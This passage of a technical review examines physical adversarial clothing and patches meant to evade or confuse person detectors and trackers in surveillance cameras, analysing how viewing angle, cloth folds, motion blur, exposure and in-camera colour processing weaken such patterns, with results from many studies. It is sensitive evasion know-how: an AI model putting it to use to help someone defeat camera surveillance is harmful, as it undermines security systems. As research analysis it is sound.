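When a wearer turns sideways by an angle $\beta$, a flat panel appears $\cos\beta$ times as wide, so about $\cos\alpha\cos\beta$ of its area is visible. At 3 m from the example camera, 37% of the panel's area is visible when the wearer is turned 60 degrees.

People crossing a camera's view mostly show it their sides. Suppose someone walks in a straight line at right angles to the direction in which the example camera points. When they enter its 90-degree field of view, their chest is already turned about 45 degrees away from the lens. At the middle of the picture, the chest is turned 90 degrees and a panel on it is no longer visible. After that, the camera records the walker's back. A single chest panel is therefore visible for at most half the crossing, and always at an angle.

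*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), by Hu, Huang and colleagues, uses the term "segment-missing problem" for the loss of effect when a camera sees only part of an adversarial patch. Printing the patch many times over the garment does not solve this, because the camera then records pieces of several neighbouring copies, and a piece is less effective than the whole. In their test with YOLOv2 on the INRIA photographs, pasting on the whole Leuven patch cut average precision to 35%, while random crops from a tiled sheet of the same patch left it at 83%.

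They designed a texture that works whichever part of it the camera captures. They first trained a generator, a network that turns random numbers into patterns, using only convolutions. A convolution applies the same small filter everywhere, so the generator has no fixed left edge or centre and can produce patterns of any size with the same statistics in every region. They then froze the generator and optimised a small block of its input. They treated the block as a torus, joining its left edge to its right and its top to its bottom, and drew random crops that could run across the joins. The finished block therefore repeats over the cloth without a seam, and the optimisation has already covered every crop that a camera might take. On the INRIA photographs, random crops of this texture cut average precision to 36%, about as low as the whole Leuven patch did.

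For the physical test, three people turned slowly in a full circle 2 m from a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. Over the whole circle the Leuven patch did almost nothing: YOLOv2's average precision was 99.5%. With the repeating texture it was 35.9%. Hu and colleagues also averaged the attack success rate over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. This average was close to 100% from the front and back and lower from the side, where the camera captures less cloth. The amount of cloth mattered a great deal:

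| Garment | Mean attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random colours | 9% |
| Skirt | 29% |
| T-shirt | 77% |
| Dress | 89% |

The camera stood 1.38 m above the ground, level with the wearers' chests, so the downward angle was about 2 degrees. The test covers turning thoroughly but does not cover camera height. Hu and colleagues also found that the clothes became less effective farther from the camera.

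Even a full-body pattern can fail from some directions. Huang and colleagues filmed their garment from all sides, with the camera mounted 5 m high and 3 m away. Success against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 stayed high in most directions but fell close to zero in a few sectors behind the wearer, where their simulation had predicted at least 95%. The lens was 3.7 m above the wearer's chest, so the 3 m must be the distance along the ground, which means the simulation misjudged a steep view of about 51 degrees.

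### Position without any pattern

Side views are also harder for detectors when the person wears ordinary clothes. Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025), in *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, measured this before testing anything else. One person stood still for a minute at each of three distances and eight body angles, in front of a camera at heights of 0.6, 1.8 and 2.4 m, and the team averaged the detector's confidence over each video. These are YOLOv3's averages in laboratory light from the highest position, where 90 and 270 degrees are the two side views:

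| Distance | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| 5 m | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 m | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

At a threshold of 0.5, a side view at 10 m would often count as a miss even without an adversarial pattern. Faster R-CNN was steadier. In the afternoon its average confidence was at or near 1.0 in every position, but at night it fell to between 0.55 and 0.60 for some side views. Raising the camera did not consistently raise or lower confidence. In the morning, YOLOv3's confidence in a person at 0 degrees and 10 m was 0.50 from the lowest camera and 0.96 from the highest.

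DEF CON's *Securing CCTV Cameras Against Blind Spots* (2024), a conference talk on the same research, reports that confidence varied with position across five detectors and four lighting conditions. These measurements provide a baseline but no evidence about adversarial patterns, and all were taken from below 4 m.

### Folds and poses

Folds in a shirt hide strips of the print, bring together parts that were apart, and tilt the rest in several directions, so the detector receives a fragmented pattern even when the wearer faces the camera. Rotating and resizing a flat square patch during optimisation doesn't reproduce these distortions.

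The first common remedy was the thin-plate spline, which Hu and colleagues added to their random changes. The software places a grid of control points on the flat pattern, moves each by a small random amount and bends the rest smoothly to follow, as a thin metal sheet would. Each coordinate of the warped pattern has the form

$$g(x,y)=a_0+a_1x+a_2y+\sum_i w_i\,r_i^2\ln r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the distance from the point $(x,y)$ to the $i$-th control point. The first three terms shift, stretch and shear the whole sheet, and the sum bends it. The software solves for the weights $w_i$ so that every control point lands exactly where it should. The warp is cheap and lets gradients through, but it only stretches a flat image. It cannot put an arm in front of the chest or turn part of the print out of sight.

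Three-dimensional body models allow a clothing pattern to be optimised for many viewing angles. The software wraps a garment around a digital body and keeps the pattern on a flat map of the garment's surface, much like the cut pieces of a sewing pattern. It renders the dressed body from random directions and calculates how each part of the map affects the detector's score. Zhu and colleagues, who made clothes from 25 mm squares, used such a model and evaluated their pattern every 18 degrees around the wearer and at distances from 2.5 to 20 m. They note that some earlier methods worked only within 30 degrees of the front and between 3 and 6 m. In physical tests, *AdvTiles* (2026), which optimises tiles on a 3D model, had success rates above 90% at most angles around the wearer. The success rate of AdvCaT, an earlier camouflage-like texture, varied widely with the angle in the same tests.

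Simulating how cloth moves can make an adversarial pattern more effective. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) simulated a walking figure in a shirt, trousers and hat, including how fabrics of different weight and stiffness would swing and crease. They then printed the clothes and filmed them from a height of 2.5 to 3 m. YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86% of frames, compared with 57% when the pattern was optimised without the cloth simulation. Leaving out only the patterned hat lowered the rate from 86% to 62%, which they attribute to the detector's reliance on the head. A shirt print leaves the head uncovered, and a high camera is less likely to lose sight of the head than of any other part of the body.

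The average across frames doesn't show how often the detector recovered. The wearer escaped detection in every frame of only 40% of the filmed videos, each about three seconds long. Without the cloth simulation, the figure was 2%.

When Huang and colleagues tested their texture, which was optimised against YOLOv5, the detector found a standing wearer in 9% of frames and a walking one in 36%. For the repeating texture of Hu and colleagues, the share rose from 8% to 53%. Swinging limbs cover the pattern and show the detector body shapes that the print does not disguise. A test on someone who stands or slowly turns therefore overstates how well a pattern works on someone walking.

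### UV-Attack and the range of simulated views

In *UV-Attack*, Li, Liang and Xiao (2025) optimised a clothing texture across many body poses. They modelled the body with a neural radiance field, a network trained on video of a person that returns the colour and density of any point in space, so that software can render new views. Their version outputs positions on a flat map of the body instead of colours, which let them swap the clothing texture in under half a second without retraining the network. At each step, the optimisation drew 100 random poses from a statistical model fitted to real human poses, along with random cameras, lights and backgrounds. This extends expectation over transformation by adding pose to the random changes.

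In rendered images of five digital people in 1,000 poses that the optimisation had not used, the texture hid the person from Fast R-CNN 92.7% of the time, compared with 28.5% for AdvCaT. With a fixed pose, the two were almost equal, at 98% and 97%, so nearly all of the gap comes from movement. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Li and colleagues rebuilt AdvCaT in their own renderer and optimised it there for a single pose.

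The texture optimised against Fast R-CNN also reached 49.5% against YOLOv8, which was not used in the optimisation, while AdvCaT reached 25%. This comparison tested transfer between detectors only in the fixed pose, not while the wearer was moving.

In physical tests the team wore printed long-sleeved tops and trousers, 1 to 5 m from the camera. Success against the detector used in the optimisation was 92% to 98% in six scenes, and 80% to 84% in three others filmed with an iPhone. Two further results matter for a print on a shirt:

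- When the pattern covered only the upper body, success against Fast R-CNN was 23%. Adding the arms raised it to 47%, and adding arms and thighs to 84%.
- When a texture optimised for one person's body was tested on another's, the success rate dropped by 20% to 35%, which the team puts down to differences in build and movement.

The camera angles used in simulation also matter. UV-Attack sampled downward angles from 0 to 30 degrees, which correspond to a walker more than 4.7 m from the example camera. Zhou and colleagues sampled 40 to 70 degrees, which correspond to distances of 1 to 3.2 m. A walker approaching the camera would pass through both ranges and the gap between them.

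Zhou and colleagues also rendered earlier patterns at those steep angles, and the results for YOLOv3 show how much the range matters:

| Pattern | 40° | 50° | 60° | 70° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCaT | 21% | 40% | 44% | 58% |
| Repeating texture (Hu and colleagues) | 67% | 81% | 84% | 92% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 87% | 97% | 97% | 96% |

The success of both older patterns rises steadily with the angle, although neither was made for such views. The most likely reason is that the detector finds people less reliably from above, but the comparison doesn't include plain clothes, which would test this. The filming angle for the printed clothes is less certain. Zhou and colleagues report 65 degrees, plus or minus 10, but a camera 2.5 to 3 m high that starts 3 m from the walker looks down on the chest at only 22 to 30 degrees.

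### Patches aimed at the tracker

Tracking software links detections over time and gives each person an identity number. *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents patches that target this step. The patch makes the detector draw a false box that overlaps the wearer's real one. Because the tracker matches boxes by overlap, it may then assign the wearer's identity number to the false box. The attack succeeds if it confuses the wearer's identity, even though the system still detects them.

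Together, three patches printed on 50 cm foam boards worked at distances from 0.8 to 4.1 m in tests, but no single patch covered the whole range. The patches generally had to stay within about 15 degrees of facing the camera, though one worked up to 30 degrees.

With the example camera, a walker cannot be within both limits at once. A chest within 4.1 m of the lens is at least 41 degrees below it, and the angle falls to 15 degrees only when the walker is about 10 m away. This comparison assumes that a tilt harms the patch about as much as a turn, because Long and colleagues turned the wearer sideways and did not raise the camera. The distances would also change with the camera's pixel density. Both corrections would have to be large for the two ranges to overlap.

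Patterns that hide the person can disrupt tracking more simply, by leaving the tracker with fewer detection boxes. In simulated video, Huang and colleagues' garment increased the longest run of lost frames from 10 to 74 for the tracker DeepSORT and from 8 to 47 for ByteTrack. With QDTrack, which also compares people's appearance over time, the longest run was 13 frames, the same as with plain clothes.

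### Printed patches in overhead imagery

Printed patches have failed most clearly in footage shot from the air. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in the Californian desert, with patches 1.2 m square fixed to a Jeep and others laid along its route. A drone filmed the Jeep in 22 videos, mostly from about 120 m up. The researchers ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the footage, three of them trained further on aerial or satellite images, and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

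The same patches had worked when pasted digitally into aerial photographs of cars. The larger one cut one detector's mean average precision from 0.45 to zero, while a random patch of the same size cut it only to 0.27. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches also produced false detections, so printing alone had not made them ineffective.

Hartnett and colleagues suspect that a mismatch in scale was the problem. One patch, 160 pixels wide, was tuned on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 cm of ground. In those images it was therefore 48 m across, 40 times the width of the print. In a digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size was enough to remove its effect.

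The footage was aerial and showed a vehicle, so it is limited as direct evidence about a shirt on a street. The patches were meant to create false boxes and draw detections away from real objects. The team also acknowledges that it tried only one attack method and optimised only one patch over random sizes, which also failed. The sensitivity to scale does carry over to clothing. The example camera's image of a print shrinks to 89.5% of its size when the walker moves from 10 m to about 11.3 m away, so a patch that sensitive would stop working within two steps.

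## Shutter time, motion blur and automatic exposure

Foreshortening and folds distort a pattern before its light reaches the lens. The print then blurs because the wearer keeps walking while the sensor collects that light. With automatic exposure, the exposure time and the shirt's brightness in the image both depend on the light in the whole scene.

### How a camera sets its exposure

The brightness $Y$ of a recorded picture follows

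$$Y\propto\frac{L\,t\,g}{N^{2}}$$

where $L$ is the light from the scene, $t$ the shutter time and $g$ the gain, the factor by which the camera amplifies the sensor's signal. $N$ is the f-number, the focal length of the lens divided by the width of its opening. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of camera pipelines in vehicles, describe a feedback loop in which software uses the finished picture to correct the exposure and gain of later frames. Surveillance cameras have the same kind of loop. According to Axis' *Troubleshooting guide for image quality*, the company's cameras adjust aperture, shutter and gain automatically until the picture has the right brightness.

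In daylight, the shutter time can be 1/250 s or less. As the light fades, the lens opens fully, and after that the shutter time has to double each time the light halves. A camera that records 25 frames a second cannot expose a frame for longer than 1/25 s. According to the trade outlet sen.news, network cameras commonly limit the shutter time to 1/25 or 1/30 s by default. Once the shutter reaches that limit, only gain can brighten the picture, until the camera switches to its infrared night mode.

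Gain amplifies noise along with the signal. A sensor cell that collects $n$ photons has a random error of about $\sqrt{n}$, so cutting the light to a quarter halves the signal-to-noise ratio, whatever the gain. ManualsLib's *Configuration and Operation*, a camera manual, gives a default gain of 36 dB, which multiplies the signal by about 63, and a maximum of 54 dB. Shrinking the frame before detection can remove some of this noise. If the software averages nine recorded pixels into one, random noise falls to about a third.

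Installers can change the order of these steps. Some Axis cameras have separate settings for normal and low light, each favouring either low blur or low noise. Other cameras allow exposures longer than a normal frame. A manual on manualedistruzioni.it describes a slow-shutter mode that doubles a normal 1/50 s exposure to 1/25 s by default and can multiply the 1/50 s by up to 64, giving 1.28 s. In that time a walker would cover 1.8 m and blur into a faint streak.

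### How far a walker smears

Someone who crosses the view at speed $v$ moves $vt$ metres during the exposure. With a pixel density of $\rho$ pixels per metre, the smear in the picture is

$$b_{px}=v\,t\,\rho$$

At 10 m, the example camera records 96 pixels per metre. A person walking at 1.4 m/s is therefore blurred across 5.4 pixels at a shutter time of 1/25 s and 0.5 pixels at 1/250 s.

For the pattern, the length of the smear on the cloth, $b=vt$, matters more. At 1/25 s it is 5.6 cm at any distance. Each point of the picture averages the colours along that length, so stripes that repeat every $p$ centimetres keep the fraction

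$$C=\left|\frac{\sin(\pi b/p)}{\pi b/p}\right|$$

of their contrast. This is the formula for averaging within a pixel, with the smear in place of the pixel's width. For $b=5.6$ cm and $p=10$ cm, $\pi b/p$ is 1.76 and $C$ is 0.56. At $p=5.6$ cm every point averages exactly one full repeat, and the stripes vanish.

| Shutter time | Smear on cloth | Recorded pixels at 10 m | Pixels at 640 input | Contrast, 5 cm repeat | Contrast, 10 cm repeat | Contrast, 20 cm repeat |
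|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/250 s | 0.6 cm | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1/100 s | 1.4 cm | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 1/50 s | 2.8 cm | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 1/25 s | 5.6 cm | 5.4 | 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 1/12.5 s | 11.2 cm | 10.8 | 3.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

At 1/25 s, a smear of 5.6 cm removes almost all the texture from clothes made of 25 mm squares, whose shortest repeat is 5 cm. A layout of hand-sized blobs keeps most of its contrast. So does the wearer's outline, because the smear only softens the edges of a torso about 45 cm wide. Moderate blur therefore removes the fine detail in a pattern well before it hides the person.

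To find the contrast left after both motion smear and resizing, multiply the fractions that each leaves. At 10 m, one pixel of the example detector's input covers 3.1 cm of cloth, which alone leaves a 10 cm repeat with 85% of its contrast. Adding the smear at 1/25 s reduces that to 47%. Beyond about 18 m, an input pixel covers more cloth than the smear does, and resizing becomes the larger loss.

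Blur acts only along the direction of movement. Vertical stripes on a person walking across the view fade, while horizontal stripes keep their contrast. A person walking straight towards the example camera blurs far less, by about 1.4 pixels at 10 m with a 1/25 s exposure, because their image only drifts down the frame and slowly grows. For this reason, an Axis manual recommends mounting cameras so that people walk towards or away from them, which also preserves printed patterns better. Patterned trousers blur unevenly because the planted leg hardly moves while the other swings forward faster than the body.

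### Clipped colours and bright backgrounds

Overexposure can turn two different colours in a print into the same colour, because a sensor cell can hold only a certain charge and further light doesn't change its reading. Suppose an orange area should record 90% of the maximum in red, 50% in green and 20% in blue. At twice the right exposure, it records 100% in red, 100% in green and 40% in blue, which is yellow. At five times the right exposure, all three reach 100% and the area is white.

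Underexposure also makes colours harder to tell apart, because it pushes them all towards black. At a tenth of the right exposure, the camera records the orange as 9% red, 5% green and 2% blue, and noise hides much of the difference between those values. Brightening the picture afterwards brightens the noise too. Colour correction then works on values that clipping or noise has already changed.

Automatic exposure targets an average brightness across the frame, so a bright background changes the exposure of everyone in front of it. Suppose the camera targets an average of 18% of full scale, and a sky 16 times as bright as the street fills half the frame. The street, including the walker, drops from 18% to about 2%, and the sky is at 34%. Headlights cover less of the frame but saturate the part they cover. If the lamps and their glare on a wet road fill a tenth of the frame at 100%, the rest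 falls from 18% to about 9%. Axis' *Wide dynamic range* (2026) explains that light scattered in the lens also lowers contrast and colour saturation over large areas.

The arithmetic assumes that every part of the frame counts equally toward exposure. Many cameras let the installer choose which zones of the image set the exposure, or exclude a bright area from the calculation. Two cameras of the same model at the same gate can therefore render the same shirt quite differently.

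### Merged exposures and temporal noise reduction

A good image sensor covers a range of about 70 dB, or roughly 3,000 to 1, between its noise floor and saturation. The brightness range of a doorway with daylight behind it can exceed that. Wide dynamic range (WDR) processing usually handles this by merging a long and a short exposure taken in quick succession, using the long one for dark areas and the short one for bright areas. Most Axis cameras have a method of this type.

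Merging exposures can preserve a pattern that would otherwise clip, but it blurs the dark and pale parts of a moving print by different amounts and shifts them against each other. If the camera takes exposures of 1/50 s and 1/800 s back to back, the dark parts, taken from the long exposure, smear over 2.8 cm, and the pale parts, taken from the short one, over about 2 mm. The midpoints of the two exposures are about 1/94 s apart, during which the walker moves 1.5 cm, so the pale parts shift by that distance relative to the dark ones. The shift is half a pixel of the detector's input at 10 m and one pixel at 5 m. It hardly changes a coarse print but disrupts the spacing of a fine one.

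Software removes the resulting double images mainly by discarding information from the exposures in which something moved or by warping the images until they line up (Gallo and Sen, 2016). If it discards an exposure, the walker's shirt loses the wider dynamic range and may clip. If it warps the images, alignment errors distort the print.

Many cameras also raise the contrast of each region separately, which brightens shadows. This can make a print visible in a dark doorway, but it changes the relative brightness of the print's areas.

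Temporal noise reduction averages each frame with those before it. In its simplest form the output is

$$y_k=a\,x_k+(1-a)\,y_{k-1}$$

where $x_k$ is the new frame, $y_{k-1}$ the previous output and $a$ the weight of the new frame. With $a=0.25$, random noise falls to 38% of its original level. On still scenery the method costs nothing. A walker, however, moves 5.6 cm between frames at 25 frames a second, and if the filter ignored motion, a 10 cm stripe pattern would keep only 15% of its contrast.

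Cameras therefore compare frames and average less where they find movement. The comparison is least reliable in a dark, noisy scene, where a small difference between two colours of a print looks like noise. The camera then keeps strong edges sharp but averages away faint detail on the moving shirt. This follows from how the filters work, but nobody appears to have measured the effect on an adversarial pattern.

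### Printed patterns filmed in motion

Nobody appears to have filmed a printed clothing pattern on a walking person at several known shutter times. Most of the evidence on recorded blur comes from cars.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested whether patches still work on moving cars. Driving fast in a small street was unsafe, so they put printed patches on three palm-sized model cars with pull-back motors and filmed them from above. An undefended YOLOv3 detector's average confidence in the moving cars was 0.92 without patches and 0.11 with them. For a version trained further on footage from the site where the team had filmed real cars, confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.23. Blur therefore did not disable these patches, which the team had deliberately made smooth. How much the blur weakened them is unknown, because the comparison without blur used full-size cars in another setting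 (0.83 without a patch and 0.01 with one), and the team does not state the shutter time or the length of the smear.

An earlier test on full-size cars gave a similar result. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) filmed printed patches on the car roofs at 25 frames a second. They divided the detector's average score with the patch by its average score without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

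| Car | Moving, sun and shade | Standing in sun | Standing in shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| White | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Movement weakened the patch slightly on the grey car, but on the white car it did so only when compared with the results in shade. The results are split only into "moving" and "static", so they do not show how the patch performs at a given length of blur. A roof patch is also far larger than a shirt print.

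Tests with people contain little sideways motion. Cao and colleagues filmed a printed patch from a car moving at about 7 km/h towards someone who stood still and faced the camera. The detector missed the person for more than two seconds, from 4 m away until contact, but scored above 0.9 when the same person held blank paper. The car moves less than 8 cm during a 1/25 s exposure, which at 4 m enlarges the print's image by about 2% and causes almost no blur.

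In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) placed a printed patch in view of a webcam. The patch suppressed the detection of moving objects as long as it stayed still itself, but a patch on a shirt moves with the wearer.

One study, *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), did vary the exposure time widely, from 1/2000 to 1/250 s. Its results do not carry over to printed patterns, because its stripes come from rapidly modulated light and the attack depends on the sensor reading its rows one after another.

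Recent evaluation methods do not isolate the effect of motion blur. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) rebuild real places in 3D to map where a fixed patch works, varying viewpoint, distance and camera settings in mostly static scenes. Yan and colleagues controlled distance and angle in their physical test. The Hikvision trial by Huang and colleagues comes closest to real conditions, but its poor-light result combines the effects of darkness, noise and blur.

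### Printed patterns in changing light

Light is easier to vary than movement, and more studies have done so. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* physically tested 30 patches at five light levels, three distances and angles from -90 to 90 degrees, and found that they could still fool an undefended detector. But the test had only 540 frames, or 18 per patch, which is too few to cover every angle at each of the 15 combinations of light and distance. Zhu and colleagues recorded 116 videos of their clothes, which were made from 25 mm squares, indoors and outdoors from morning to nightfall, and report that the clothes evaded several detectors. The place, distance and number of people changed along with the time of day, so this footage does not isolate the effect of light.

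Long and colleagues varied picture brightness from black to white in ten steps by changing the camera's ISO setting, a measure of gain. Their tracker-confusing patches worked better in fairly dark pictures, where the detector drew more false boxes. Lowering the gain in a fixed scene differs from nightfall, though, because it doesn't lengthen the shutter time or add noise.

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh report the most detailed measurements in *Breaking the Illusion* (2024). They set up household objects and a picture of a person indoors and varied the light from 4 to 61 lux at a fixed exposure time, so that the picture could clip. One patch, designed to suppress every detection from anywhere in the scene, kept working as the scene darkened but failed once the picture clipped, and the detector then did as well as with no patch. When software changed the brightness of a digital version instead,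 the patch worked over the whole range.

A smaller patch that had to overlap its target behaved less consistently. These are the detector's average confidences in two of the targets:

| Light | Picture of a person | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|
| No patch, normal light | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 4 lux | 0.63 | not available |
| 6 lux | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| 10 lux | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 15 lux | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 25 lux | 0.17 | 0.60 |
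| 61 lux | 0.01 | 0.71 |

The patch hid the person better in bright light and the racket better in dim light. Schack and colleagues suggest that the smaller patch had fewer bright spots and so clipped less. They measured the baseline without a patch only in normal light, so part of the drop to 0.01 may come from overexposure of the person. Whether a patch works better in bright or dim light depends on the patch and the target, so a low-light result for one pattern may not hold for others.

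Lamps differ in more than brightness. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that, with printed patches present, YOLOv2 missed its target in every frame under LED lamps and found it in fewer than 40% of frames under halogen. The researchers point out that such counts don't account for how well the detector does without a patch.

### Blur and weather added by software

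Software can blur a picture by an exact amount, but only after a camera has captured it. Schack and colleagues ran the patched scene through low-pass filters, which remove fine detail in every direction. Under heavy filtering, the detector's results were the same with and without the patch. The patch lowered them only when the filter let finer detail through, so this patch's effect depended on its fine detail.

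Milder and mixed image changes weaken adversarial patterns less. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, pasted roof patches into aerial photographs and applied one of seven conditions at random: brightening by up to a factor of two, darkening, snow, rain with a blur 7 pixels wide, fog with blur, autumn colours or no change. The patch reduced the detector's score by an average of 64% with these conditions, compared with 73% without them. The conditions also lowered the detector's mean average precision on unpatched images from 56% to 34%. Woo and Lee give no separate figure for blur.

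By Woo and Lee's main measure, including the weather in the optimisation weakened the patch, to 54% in both clear and altered images. Mean average precision in altered images suggests the opposite, as it was slightly lower with the weather-trained patch (6.4%) than with the other (7.1%).

Papers also differ in whether they optimise for blur. Thys and colleagues noted that a camera may add blur but left it out of their random transformations, while Long and colleagues included it. Blur that spreads evenly in all directions is still a poor model of sideways motion blur, which leaves horizontal edges sharp.

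Motion blur can mislead a neural network even when clothing has no adversarial print. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presents an attack that computes natural-looking blur to make a network fail. Blur from a person walking is not computed for this purpose, but it might still cause errors, which is one more reason to film a plain shirt at the same shutter time as a control.

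### Reading exposure faults in footage

Several of these effects leave distinct marks in recorded video.

| What the footage shows | Likely cause | Effect on a print |
|---|---|---|
| Upright edges soft, level edges and background sharp | sideways motion during a long exposure | fine detail across the movement averages away |
| Mover and background equally soft | poor focus or low resolution | fine detail fades in all directions |
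| Flat white or oddly pale areas | overexposure | different colours merge |
| Dark figure against a bright sky or doorway | exposure set by the background | colours crowd together near black |
| Whole picture darkens as a car passes | exposure loop reacting to headlights | brightness changes from frame to frame |
| One displaced copy of an edge | merged exposures | pale and dark parts shift apart |
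| Faint trail that fades over several frames | temporal noise reduction | past positions mix with the present one |

The word "ghosting" is ambiguous, because Swann's *Understanding Motion Blur and How to Manage It* notes that some users apply it to ordinary motion blur. Stepping through the recording frame by frame helps to tell the causes apart, since a long exposure smears the walker within a single frame, while noise reduction leaves a trail that includes the walker's positions in earlier frames. Video compression can also leave trails, so an uncompressed or high-quality recording makes the diagnosis more certain.

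Rearranging the blur formula also gives an estimate of the shutter time from a smear, $t=b_{px}/(v\rho)$. If an upright edge on a walker spreads over 5 pixels more than a similar edge on a still object, at 96 pixels per metre and 1.4 m/s, the exposure lasted about 0.037 s, or 1/27 s. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the assumed walking speed and direction, and merged exposures make it unreliable.

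The clip needs to show movement and come from the hour in question. Axis warns that a slow shutter can make night footage of a still scene look fine, with motion blur appearing only when something moves.

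## Colour processing inside the camera

Two cameras mounted side by side can record clearly different colours for the same cloth, even at the same exposure, because their sensors and image signal processors (ISPs) differ. An adversarial pattern depends on particular colours in a particular layout, so a colour shift can weaken it even when its shapes stay sharp. Printing also shifts the colours before any camera records the shirt.

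### Ink and the non-printability term

A screen can show vivid colours that no ink can match. When a pattern contains such a colour, the printer's software substitutes one that the printer can produce, so the print is duller than the file. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured this loss on their own printer by printing a chart of 216 colours, scanning it and comparing the scan with the original. The median difference was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. Mean chroma, a measure of vividness, fell by 46%.

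Most pattern designers allow for this with the non-printability score, one of the three terms that Thys and colleagues minimised:

$$L_{nps}=\sum_{p\in P}\;\min_{c\in C}|p-c|$$

Here $p$ is a pixel of the pattern $P$, and $C$ is a list of printable colours. For example, a red of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) adds 0.21 to the score if the nearest printable red is (0.75, 0.2, 0.2). The optimisation moves each pixel towards a printable colour unless the change would worsen the detector's score by more than it reduces the penalty. Because the term is only a penalty, a finished pattern can still contain colours that the printer will alter.

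The list $C$ usually depends on a camera as well as a printer. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Sharif and colleagues introduced the score for printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. They photographed a printed palette covering a fifth of the RGB colour range and treated the colours in the photograph as printable. *DOEPatch* (2023) used a similar method for a 30 cm T-shirt print, capturing the colours with one phone. A surveillance camera would have produced a different list from the same palette, so a low score does not protect a pattern against a change of camera. Other designers reuse a generic list without measuring colours, a practice that Shrestha and colleagues criticise.

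Another test used two simulated patches for vehicle roofs to measure how much an accurate list of printable colours matters. The patches shared all 17 optimisation settings and differed only in their available colours. One used an even spread of RGB values, and the other used colours measured from the printer. The results count only success beyond that of an ordinary decal of the same size. The measured colours increased success against three of six models that label every pixel of an image, by up to 12 points. They reduced it against a model that finds objects from a text description and against two of four detectors, but neither patch gained more than 2.6 points over the decal on any detector.

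Dullness did not explain these differences, because palettes with the same number of colours, the same lightness and the same vividness, but different hues, gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%. How printing affects a pattern therefore depends on which hues the printer can produce and which model is in use. The team's printed decals on model cars had no successes, but the test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate that the simulation had predicted.

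The printability score can also make patches less effective. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) reports that printed patches never produced a false "stop sign" detection with a confidence above 0.5, and attributes this to the narrower choice of colours. Black-and-white patches avoid this problem, and *Ti-Patch* (2024), which attacks software that rates video quality, includes some. *TRAP* (2026) fits a small neural network to a colour board and a photograph of its print, so that the optimisation works with the colours that the camera will record. The network models the combined effect of the printer, lamp and camera, so changing any of them makes it less accurate.

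### From cloth to raw readings

Light reaching the lens from a point on the shirt depends on the lamp and the dye. Each sensor cell lies behind a red, green or blue filter, and a cell with filter $k$ records

$$v_k=\int E(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,Q_k(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

where $E$ is the strength of the illumination at wavelength $\lambda$, $R$ the share that the cloth reflects and $Q_k$ the sensitivity of the cell behind its filter. Three numbers thus stand for a whole spectrum. Two dyes with different spectra can give the same three numbers under one lamp and different numbers under another. They can also match on one sensor and differ on the next, because manufacturers use different filters. If a print relies on the contrast between two such dyes, that contrast can shrink when the street lamps come on.

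Once digitised, these readings form a RAW image, which holds one number per cell, each for a single colour (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021, *All You Need is RAW*).

Demosaicing fills in the two missing colours at each cell from its neighbours. In the usual layout, half of the cells are green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. If the example camera's sensor has one cell per recorded pixel, its red cells stand in every second column, and at 10 m they sample the shirt 48 times per metre instead of 96. The shortest red-and-black repeat they can record is 4.2 cm, compared with 2.1 cm for the full grid. Finer detail produces coloured fringes that are not on the cloth, and their form depends on the method each manufacturer uses. After the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels, the shortest recordable repeat at 10 m is 6.25 cm, so demosaicing weakens a pattern little further. It weakens patterns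 more when the detector runs on full-size tiles.

### White balance, colour matrix and tone curve

Three further steps change colours without blurring anything.

White balance multiplies the red and blue values by gains that should make grey objects look grey under any light. An automatic camera estimates those gains from the picture. One simple method assumes that the whole scene averages to grey, so a large brick wall in view makes the camera reduce red and increase blue across the image, including on anyone in front of the wall.

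A colour matrix then mixes the three channels to compensate for the sensor's filters. Each output channel is a weighted sum of all three inputs, for example

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.6&-0.4&-0.2\\-0.3&1.5&-0.2\\0&-0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the colour correction matrix adds up to 1, so neutral grey stays the same while other colours become more vivid. Manufacturers choose how strongly to apply this correction, and a weaker one amplifies noise less.

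The tone curve, often $y=x^{1/\gamma}$, brightens dark areas and compresses bright ones. A higher $\gamma$ increases the difference between two dark colours and reduces the difference between two bright ones.

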